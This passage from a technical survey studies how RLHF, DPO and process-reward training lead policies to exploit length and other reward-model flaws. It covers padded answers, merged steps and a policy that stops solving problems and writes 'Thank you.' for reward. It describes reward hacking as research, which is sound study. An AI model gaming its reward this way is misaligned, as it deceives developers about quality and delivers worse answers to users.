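| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | no learning | no learning | 72 tokens, 44% |
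| Long answers left out | 127 tokens, 48% | no learning | no learning |

None of the changes kept answers at their original length, and all of them lowered the final reward. Where the table shows "no learning", the reward did not rise during training, which suggests that the policy could improve little besides length. The best result came from reward scaling on WebGPT, which removed about 100 of the 130 tokens that standard PPO had added and lowered the win rate by only one point, well within the margin of error. Those 100 tokens had raised the reward by 0.3 points without noticeably improving the answers.

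Changing the reward model's training data had a larger effect in one case. With the length-balanced Stack data, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and they beat the answers from standard PPO 57% of the time. So PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. A run against the harmlessness reward model, which gave longer answers slightly lower scores, supports this. Its answers didn't get longer either, though they eventually became strange in other ways.

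Reducing the correlation between length and score doesn't always shorten the answers. Random re-pairing weakened the correlation on RLCD, but the policy trained with the new reward model wrote 112 tokens on average, up from 94 with the original. Even a weaker preference for length can have a large effect if the policy can keep exploiting it.

### Length growth with a modern reward model

The same growth occurs with much newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on real user prompts, with reasoning mode switched off. They used a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series, whose developers had curated their data against verbosity. Even so, 400 steps of GRPO doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's mean answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult requests for which a language model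 grades the answers. Answers can therefore still grow longer in training even when length and score correlate only weakly on ordinary answers.

The researchers compared standard GRPO with their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3). They also tested on AlpacaEval, where the reported win rate is statistically corrected for length, unlike Arena-Hard-Auto scores.

| Policy | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
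|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, initial | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 40.1 (737 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 (1,377 tokens) | 44.1 (859 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, initial | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 50.2 (778 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) | 55.8 (765 tokens) |

After GRPO training, the smaller model's score rose 19 points on the benchmark without a length correction and fell 6 points on the benchmark with one. The prompts also differ, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. But GR3 matched or exceeded GRPO's scores in all four comparisons with 42% to 57% fewer tokens, so the improvement on these benchmarks did not require the extra length.

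GR3 multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\bar\ell$ is the mean length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of half that length 86%, and one of twice that length 60%. Comparing each answer with its own group allows longer answers to prompts that need them, which a fixed token limit does not.

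The more common alternative is to subtract a penalty, as in $R-\lambda\ell$. A policy can then raise its score by writing less, whether or not the answer is good. With multiplication, an answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is, and length matters more as the reward rises. In the researchers' tests, subtraction quickly shortened answers and led to a lower task reward at every value of $\lambda$ they tried.

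The protection fails when rewards are continuous and all answers in a group are equally bad but have rewards slightly above 0. Multiplication then creates only tiny differences between the rewards, but GRPO's normalisation scales these up, so the shortest bad answer gets a large positive advantage. Multiplication helps in the more usual case, where the rewards differ enough to outweigh the length factor.

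Li and colleagues used a short calibration run to choose the largest $\alpha$ for which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would almost never get a negative advantage. For chat, this value was only 0.00133. At that setting, increasing an answer's length from the average to twice the average reduces its reward by 0.13%, and it is not obvious how such a small penalty could halve the length of the answers.

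Answer length under GR3 first rose and then fell, while under GRPO it kept rising. The shape of the reward probably explains this. The researchers passed the reward model's scores through a logistic function, $R=\sigma(s-s_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $s$ is the score of the policy's answer and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of a reference answer. Early in training, raising the lead over the reference from 0 points to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, so the length penalty hardly matters. Raising it from 7 points to 8 adds less than 0.0006, about half of what doubling the length subtracts. From then on, padding lowers the reward more than it raises it. The researchers give a similar explanation, that the policy first improves the quality of its answers and then drops unnecessary text.

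### Length in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, length enters the implicit reward in another way. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and the prompt-only term is left out. Suppose a policy makes every token of two answers 1% more probable than the reference model does. The sum is then about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 2 for a 200-token answer. When the preferred answer in a training pair is the longer one, a small, uniform increase like this lowers the loss without reflecting anything specific about the better answer.

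Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Anthropic's HH dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5%. In TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of 8%. Despite these small gaps, DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower $\beta$ made them longer still. Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their datasets and got mean lengths of 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD, all longer than the starting model's but shorter than PPO's.

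The sum over tokens can't be the full explanation. When Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward on the answers in the preference data, it had little or no relation to length. On answers written by the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The bias therefore showed up mainly on text unlike the training data, so a check on held-out preference pairs would not have revealed it. Similarly, a reward model's slope for length does the most damage when it is extrapolated beyond the training data.

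Their remedy starts from an objective that subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives DPO's usual log-ratio plus $\alpha|y|$, and inserting this into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right).$$

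The added terms let length explain part of the preference, which leaves less for the policy to fit. They therefore don't reward length, despite their positive sign. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the expression in brackets starts at 1 instead of 0, and the pair's gradient gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. At the start of training, pairs with this length difference in which people preferred the shorter answer count almost three times as much as those in which they preferred the longer one.

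In the experiments, length regularisation kept answer lengths much closer to the starting model's and left GPT-4's verdicts about the same. Standard DPO can also keep answers short with a high $\beta$, but then the policy learns little. Length-regularised runs with a lower $\beta$ matched the answer lengths of these high-$\beta$ runs, with win rates close to 20% better on HH and close to 15% better on TL;DR.

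Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the implicit reward itself. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward must exceed the other's. Without a reference model, dividing by length is essential. A 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total of −200, while an equally fluent 100-token answer has a total of −100. To rank the longer answer higher on totals, the policy would have to make that answer's tokens far more probable than is natural. Removing the division led the policy to produce long, repetitive text and lowered its length-controlled win rate on a newer version of AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version of Mistral-7B and from 32.1% to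 19.1% for another.

Average log-probability still rose with length after training. The rank correlation was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues note that SimPO's answers were nonetheless about as long as DPO's or slightly longer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods' average answer lengths were within 1% of each other and a little below the starting model's.

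That last result is hard to reconcile with the doubling that Park and colleagues observed. The training data may explain the difference. For the Llama run, the starting model generated the answers in the preference pairs, so they resembled what the policy would later produce. Park and colleagues used stored answers from elsewhere. If DPO's length bias comes mostly from extrapolation, pairs that resemble the policy's own outputs should reduce it. The two studies also differ in model size and quality, so this explanation remains a guess.

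Meng and colleagues also tested length-regularised DPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 0.5 to 2.3 points above standard DPO in three of four settings and 0.6 points below it in the fourth. SimPO beat both in all four settings by at least 3.6 points. Length normalisation explains only part of SimPO's lead. In the first Mistral setting, SimPO scored 21.5% with its margin and 16.8% without it, while DPO scored 15.1%, so most of the lead there depended on the margin.

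### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Longer answers are a drawback in themselves, but the greater danger is that a policy keeps lengthening them after quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues found this pattern for learned rewards in general. Their curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. Reward models of different sizes had nearly the same $\alpha$. Since larger ones gave better true scores, their $\beta$ must have been smaller, which puts the peak at a larger $d$. Policy size made little difference, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and true reward.

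In the WebGPT experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the reward rose by 0.20 under the stronger KL penalty, with 0.03 of that coming from improvements at a given length. Under the standard, weaker penalty, it rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 came from such improvements. The extra optimisation allowed by the weaker penalty therefore added 0.62 points of reward, all of it from length. RLCD didn't follow this pattern, since the non-length share of its gain was higher under the standard penalty (27%) than under the stronger one (19%).

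These runs had no measure of true quality to compare with the reward, and the trained policies still beat the starting model. Other experiments give evidence of an actual decline, such as Qwen3-4B's 6-point drop on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Park and colleagues followed a DPO run on HH over two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's and the win rate peaked. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. The length-regularised run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than the unregularised run, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

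Park and colleagues conclude that DPO's early peak is probably due to length exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* casts doubt on this. In its experiments, win rates under DPO-style training followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO. A length correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but it did not prevent the later decline and may have made it worse. Both findings can hold if length is the easiest flaw to exploit in some datasets, while in others different flaws are just as easy to exploit. Correcting for length would then delay the peak only in the first group. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case where another flaw took over, in which a length penalty in GRPO shortened the answers but made the policy overconfident and less accurate on factual questions.

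Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. KL divergence alone can't identify it, because the relationship between KL divergence and quality depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. Most of the studies above use language models as judges, and a judge biased towards long answers will place the peak too late. GRPO training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto but lowered it on length-controlled AlpacaEval, so a developer's decision to keep the trained version would depend on which benchmark they used.

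## Length and other surface cues in step-by-step scoring

A process reward model scores a solution one step at a time, so length can affect the result in two ways. A long step may score higher than a short one with the same content, and a solution with more steps receives more scores. A policy in training controls both how much it writes in each step and where it begins a new one.

### How a step gets its score

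Many process reward models are language models that give a yes-or-no verdict on the latest step. After reading the solution up to that step, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for each token that could come next. Zheng and colleagues use only two of these logits, $l_+$ for a token that means "correct" and $l_-$ for one that means "incorrect":

$$r=\frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+}+e^{l_-}}=\sigma(l_+-l_-).$$

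This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two verdicts in place of two answers. If the logit for "correct" is two points higher than the other, the step scores 0.88. Other developers replace the model's output layer with one that produces a single number, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. In either design, any feature of the text, including its length, can influence the score.

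Formatting partly determines what counts as a step. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, split solutions at blank lines. Under that rule, a policy can merge two steps by leaving out the blank line between them.

### Labels from people and labels from sampling

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 judgements on single steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without annotators. A language model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and the share that reach the known final answer indicates how good the step is. PPO with the resulting step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder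 MATH set.

These labels are themselves a proxy. As Liu and colleagues explain, a step label can represent local correctness or the step's expected contribution to the final answer, and sampling measures the expected contribution. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while a hard label counts the step as correct if at least one does. If a step is wrong but the model recovers in 10% of continuations, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, so the hard label is "correct" 57% of the time. On a very hard problem, a correct step from which only 5% of continuations succeed gets a hard label of "incorrect" 66% of the time.

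Soft labels could also favour long steps. If the model gets each remaining calculation right 90% of the time, a correct step that leaves four calculations to do would get a label of about 0.66, while a longer, equally correct step that leaves two would get 0.81. This follows from how the labels work, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is.

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on four datasets to compare label sources. They measured the models' best-of-8 accuracy on seven benchmarks and also tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. ProcessBench includes Olympiad-level problems, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones.

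| Source of the step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best error detection, with the least data. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95% of the sound solutions on the hardest part of ProcessBench but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The four models had nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy, and none beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

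Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to best-of-$n$ testing, which checks only final answers and so does not penalize a process reward model for accepting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. In four publicly available models, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This suggests that models meant to score the reasoning were, to a large extent, scoring the answer.

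To address this, the team kept only examples where the sampled continuations and a language model judge agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data. Training on this subset gave roughly the same ProcessBench result as training on all the judge's labels.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum

Ranking solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number, and the rule for combining them creates its own length incentive. For example, one solution might have three steps and another six, with every step scoring 0.9.

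| Rule | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy whose solution has three steps scoring 0.9 each can double its reward by splitting each step into two that also score 0.9, or by adding three harmless remarks with the same score. With a product, every extra step lowers the reward unless it scores a perfect 1, so the policy does best to merge its reasoning into a few large steps. Merging raises the reward further if the reward model also scores long steps higher.

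The minimum looks neutral here only because all the scores are equal. Real scores vary, and a longer list is more likely to include a low one. If scores were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.85 for three steps and 0.83 for six. The minimum therefore mildly favors fewer steps, but much less than the product does.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. If each score is the probability that the step itself is correct, multiplying the scores or taking their minimum is reasonable. Scores learned from sampled continuations already estimate the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If that estimate is 90% after each of six steps, the solution has a 90% chance of success, but multiplying the scores gives 53%. Zhang and colleagues argue for using the last step's score in this case. It worked much better than the product or the minimum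 for several models trained on sampled labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

### Training on the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, often discounting distant ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this summation is the main reason policies exploit process reward models. When developers use these models to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, but in training they add the step scores together, and the possible range of that sum grows with the number of steps.

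Their method, PURE, credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's reward, and later steps with nothing. To do this without rewriting the training code, it first transforms the rewards:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The fraction gives low rewards more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward, so ordinary summation gives the minimum.

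One solution from their training runs illustrates the difference. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out, with several mistakes. The scores in this example run from about −1 to 1, and $T$ is 1, so the last column is a softened version of the minimum.

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
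| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step rewards are summed, the planning steps get large positive credit even though the solution fails, and all the solving steps get negative credit, including the good ones. The policy learns to plan without solving anything. PURE lowers the probability of every step and lowers that of the first wrong step the most.

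To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. PURE reached 49.3% without reference answers, compared with 48.3% for a verifiable reward. It also matched the verifiable reward's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in about 30% of the training steps. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

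That last gain is fragile because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. Accuracy there rose from 60% to 82.5%. Without AMC23, the averages for the three kinds of reward are 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. The evidence is stronger for the other two base models, where the mixed reward still beats PURE alone by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

Using the minimum delayed the exploitation but did not stop it. In every run that relied on the process reward model alone, the policy's reward eventually rose while its accuracy fell. In the 7B run this happened around training step 270, when the policy stopped attempting the problems and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. A model that scores each step without seeing the later ones can't detect that no solution follows, so it doesn't penalize a harmless opening remark. The verifiable rewards prevented this because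 these responses never contain the right answer.

The researchers also found a length incentive in the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts from rewards to get advantages. For each step in a solution, one version subtracted the average reward per step of the other solutions in the group. A solution with more steps therefore lost more than a solution with the same total reward and fewer steps. The policy ended up writing each solution as a single very long step, which makes step-by-step scoring pointless. A baseline computed over tokens and divided by a fixed maximum length avoided this.

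Extremely long, repetitive solutions caused another failure in a run that combined verifiable rewards with doubled process rewards. A few of these solutions ended in the right answer, so the checker marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates of their first appearance. The process reward model could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no such text. Giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy began to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

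### Longer steps, higher scores

Neutral rules for combining step scores can't correct scores that already favour long steps. Zheng and colleagues, who claim to be the first to identify this bias in process reward models, tested for it with counterfactual pairs. They lengthened steps by repeating them once or having DeepSeek-V3 reword them at greater length, then scored both versions with the same reward model. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

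The reworded steps are less certain to have kept the original content. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to preserve the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes, and 95.3% of the 300 pairs they checked by hand passed. Even a faithful rewrite changes more than length. In one example, the original step begins "Figure out r", while the rewrite explains that simplifying the equation gives the value of $r$. The rewrite is smoother and its reasoning is perhaps clearer, and a model might reward either quality. Duplicating a step avoids this problem because the second copy adds no content or polish, but the chart the researchers present as evidence compares original steps with reworded ones. The effect of length is probably real, but some of what the chart shows may be a preference for fluent explanation.

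Their correction, CoLD, starts from the causal graph in which a step's length affects its score alongside its correctness. The aim is to keep length fixed and isolate the part of the score that correctness explains:

$$P(\text{actual correctness},\ \text{length }\ell)-P(\text{correctness removed},\ \text{length }\ell).$$

Here $P$ is the model's score. Nobody can observe the second term, since no real step has a length but no content to be right or wrong about. CoLD approximates it with an auxiliary network, the bias estimator, and a simple penalty. The corrected score is

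$$r^*(x)=r(x)\,\sigma(b(\tilde x))-c\,\sigma(b(\tilde x))-\alpha\,\ell(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the original score of step $x$, $b$ is the bias estimator, $\tilde x$ is a scrambled copy of the step, $\ell(x)$ is its length in tokens, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

CoLD has three parts:

- The length penalty $\alpha\,\ell(x)$ subtracts a fixed amount per token. At the best setting, $\alpha=0.0001$, an extra 100 tokens cost 0.01 points.
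- The bias estimator is a small language model that should respond to length and wordiness but not to meaning. To hide the meaning, the researchers shift each token's number in the vocabulary by a random amount of up to five, which garbles the words but keeps their count.
- Joint training updates the reward model and the estimator together. It penalises correlation between the reward model's scores and length, rewards such correlation in the estimator, and requires the product of their outputs to predict the correctness labels.

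The first two terms of the formula combine to $(r-c)\,\sigma(b)$. The researchers recommend $c=1.1$. Since $r$ is always below 1, $r-c$ is then negative, and a larger bias estimate always lowers the score. Suppose the estimator's output $\sigma(b)$ is 0.5 for a short step and 0.6 for its padded version. Padding then lowers the score of a step with $r=0.9$ by 0.02 and that of a step with $r=0.3$ by 0.08. But $c=0.7$ worked best for one of the policies they tested. With that value, $r-c$ is positive for the step with $r=0.9$, and padding raises its score by 0.02 before the length penalty. So the formula doesn't guarantee a correction in the right direction for every step.

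A related weakness of joint training is that it pushes the correlation between score and length towards zero, including any part that is justified because very short steps are more often wrong.

### How well the correction works

Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD with best-of-16 sampling, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table shows the accuracy and mean length in tokens of the selected solutions on MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of easier problems.

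| Policy | MATH500, original | MATH500, CoLD | GSM-Plus, original | GSM-Plus, CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% (556) | 49.2% (313) | 71.0% (325) | 73.8% (203) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% (555) | 37.2% (376) | 59.5% (336) | 61.4% (239) |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% (411) | 31.4% (309) | 59.1% (288) | 60.3% (243) |

The selected solutions became much shorter in every case, but the gains in accuracy were less uniform. On MATH500, Llama-3-70B gained 22 correct answers out of 500, while MuggleMath-13B gained five and MetaMath-Mistral-7B only one. Accuracy also rose for two newer and much stronger policies, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-v3.1. Four debiasing methods designed for whole answers all scored below CoLD on average.

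The test favours a length correction because eight of the 16 candidates for each problem are lengthened versions of the other eight. A reward model that avoids the lengthened versions will select shorter text without choosing better reasoning. Length bias also does more harm here than among ordinary candidates, because every wrong solution has a lengthened version that may outscore a short, correct one. The drop from 556 to 313 tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much CoLD would shorten the selected solutions in normal use.

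ProcessBench has no padded copies, so the evidence from it is more independent. CoLD's model reached an average F1 of 60.9 there, compared with 56.5 for the model Zhang and colleagues trained from a similar base on the same human labels.

To see which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the MATH500 results with Llama-3-70B:

| Parts in use | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
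| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% or 43.2% | 495 |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 525 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 495 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313 |

The second row has two accuracies because the paper's tables give different figures for the length penalty alone: 44.8% in the main comparison and 43.2% in the ablation table. Both tables give an average of 58.2% over the two benchmarks, which is consistent only with 44.8%. The discrepancy affects Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a penalty alone can reduce accuracy, perhaps by removing useful steps along with redundant ones. If 44.8% is right, the penalty had no effect on MATH500 accuracy and slightly raised accuracy on GSM-Plus. With the other two policies, it changed MATH500 accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

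A strong penalty reduces accuracy. With all three parts in use, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 42.4%. At that strength, 100 extra tokens lower the score by a full point, which is the entire range of the original score. The harm therefore seems to come from the size of the penalty, not from using one without a bias estimator. The penalty also accounts for most of the reduction in length. Without it, the other two parts keep 3.4 of the 4.4 percentage points of accuracy gained but shorten the output by only 61 tokens instead of 243.

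To test what a policy learns from the corrected scores, the researchers added CoLD to ReasonFlux-PRM, an existing process reward model, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO. They report that the policy solved more MATH500 problems and wrote shorter solutions than one trained with the uncorrected model. This is the most relevant result for training, but it has the weakest support because it covers a single small policy and appears only in a chart, with no numbers in the text.

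### High scores for plausible mistakes

A step can also look right for reasons other than its length. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe overcredit bias, a tendency to give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. They measured it on PRMBench, for which a language model inserted several types of error into solutions and people checked the results. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 95.4% of the correct steps but only 30.7% of the incorrect ones.

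PRMBench also treats redundant steps as errors, which connects this bias to verbosity. The same model scored 65.5 overall but only 49.1 on redundant steps. A policy trained on such a model would be penalized little for repeating itself.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. If a model can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, the standard cross-entropy loss trains it to predict the base rate, 0.73, for every step. A cut-off of 0.5 then accepts them all.

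The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues trained their released model on filtered automatic labels, not on PRM800K, so PRM800K's balance can't directly explain the model's errors. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, accepted 42% of the incorrect steps in the same comparison. GenPRM-7B, which writes a critique before its verdict, erred in the other direction, catching 74% of the incorrect steps but rejecting almost half of the correct ones.

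The researchers argue that accepting wrong steps does more damage than rejecting correct ones. Suppose that a reward model only accepts or rejects solutions, and that best-of-$n$ picks one of the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong ones that the model accepts, and $m$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. As $n$ grows, the accuracy of the selected solution approaches

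$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

If the model never accepts a wrong solution ($a=0$), this limit is 1 however many correct ones it rejects, so sampling more solutions makes up for the rejections. If it accepts some wrong ones, no amount of sampling gets past the limit, and rejecting more correct solutions (a higher $m$) lowers it.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model on comparisons instead of separate labels. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect next step after the same beginning, and training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between their scores. The existing labels in PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps because they come too early. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. They then dropped the pairs that the starting model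 ranked incorrectly and trained on the rest from easiest to hardest.

| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Separate labels, with the added steps | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Comparisons, without the added steps | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

Adding data without the comparisons barely helped, and the full method made the largest difference. But PRISM rejects three times as many correct steps as the original model. If these rates applied to whole solutions and 30% of a policy's solutions were correct, the best-of-$n$ limit would rise from 37% to 44%. Ignoring the rejected correct solutions would make the gain look larger, from 38% to 48%. PRISM's score on redundant steps rose only to 50–54, depending on the training round, so the method hardly addresses verbosity.

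It might even encourage a different kind of length. Many of the added "wrong" steps are valid statements that skip some intermediate work, such as giving the root of an equation before simplifying it. A capable policy that leaves out routine algebra writes the same kind of step, so a model trained to reject such steps could favour solutions that spell everything out. The rise in rejected correct steps is compatible with this, but could have other causes. Scoring terse and detailed versions of the same correct solution would show whether the model prefers the detailed ones.

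The results beyond PRMBench are mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report better accuracy in best-of-$n$ sampling and in guided search, which uses the model's scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. On ProcessBench, however, PRISM's F1 after the last reported round was 0.6 points higher than the original model's on GSM8K but lower on the other three sets, by up to 1.9 points. Agrawal and colleagues nonetheless claim in their summary that F1 improved on both benchmarks.

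The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using either PRISM or the original model as the reward. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for the policy trained with the original model, but it scored slightly lower on two harder benchmarks. PRISM was therefore the better reward on grade-school problems, but the researchers give no scores from before training, so the results don't show whether either reward improved the policy.

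## Chain length as an explicit reward or penalty

Reward models learn a preference for length by accident, but developers of reasoning models also deliberately add a length term to the reward, either to encourage long chains of thought or to shorten them. The rest of the reward is normally a verifiable check of the final answer, so when training produces padding or guesswork, the cause is usually the length term or the training loss.

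### Why long chains looked like better reasoning

OpenAI's o1 model (2024) wrote far longer chains of thought than earlier models and used the extra text to catch mistakes, go back and try other approaches. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer answers as its accuracy rose. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work.

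In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found more direct support for long chains. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either long or short worked solutions. With long chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, accuracy on MATH-500 passed 70% and was still rising at the largest amount of data. With short solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, it levelled off below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the long-chain model's accuracy and almost nothing to the short-chain model's.

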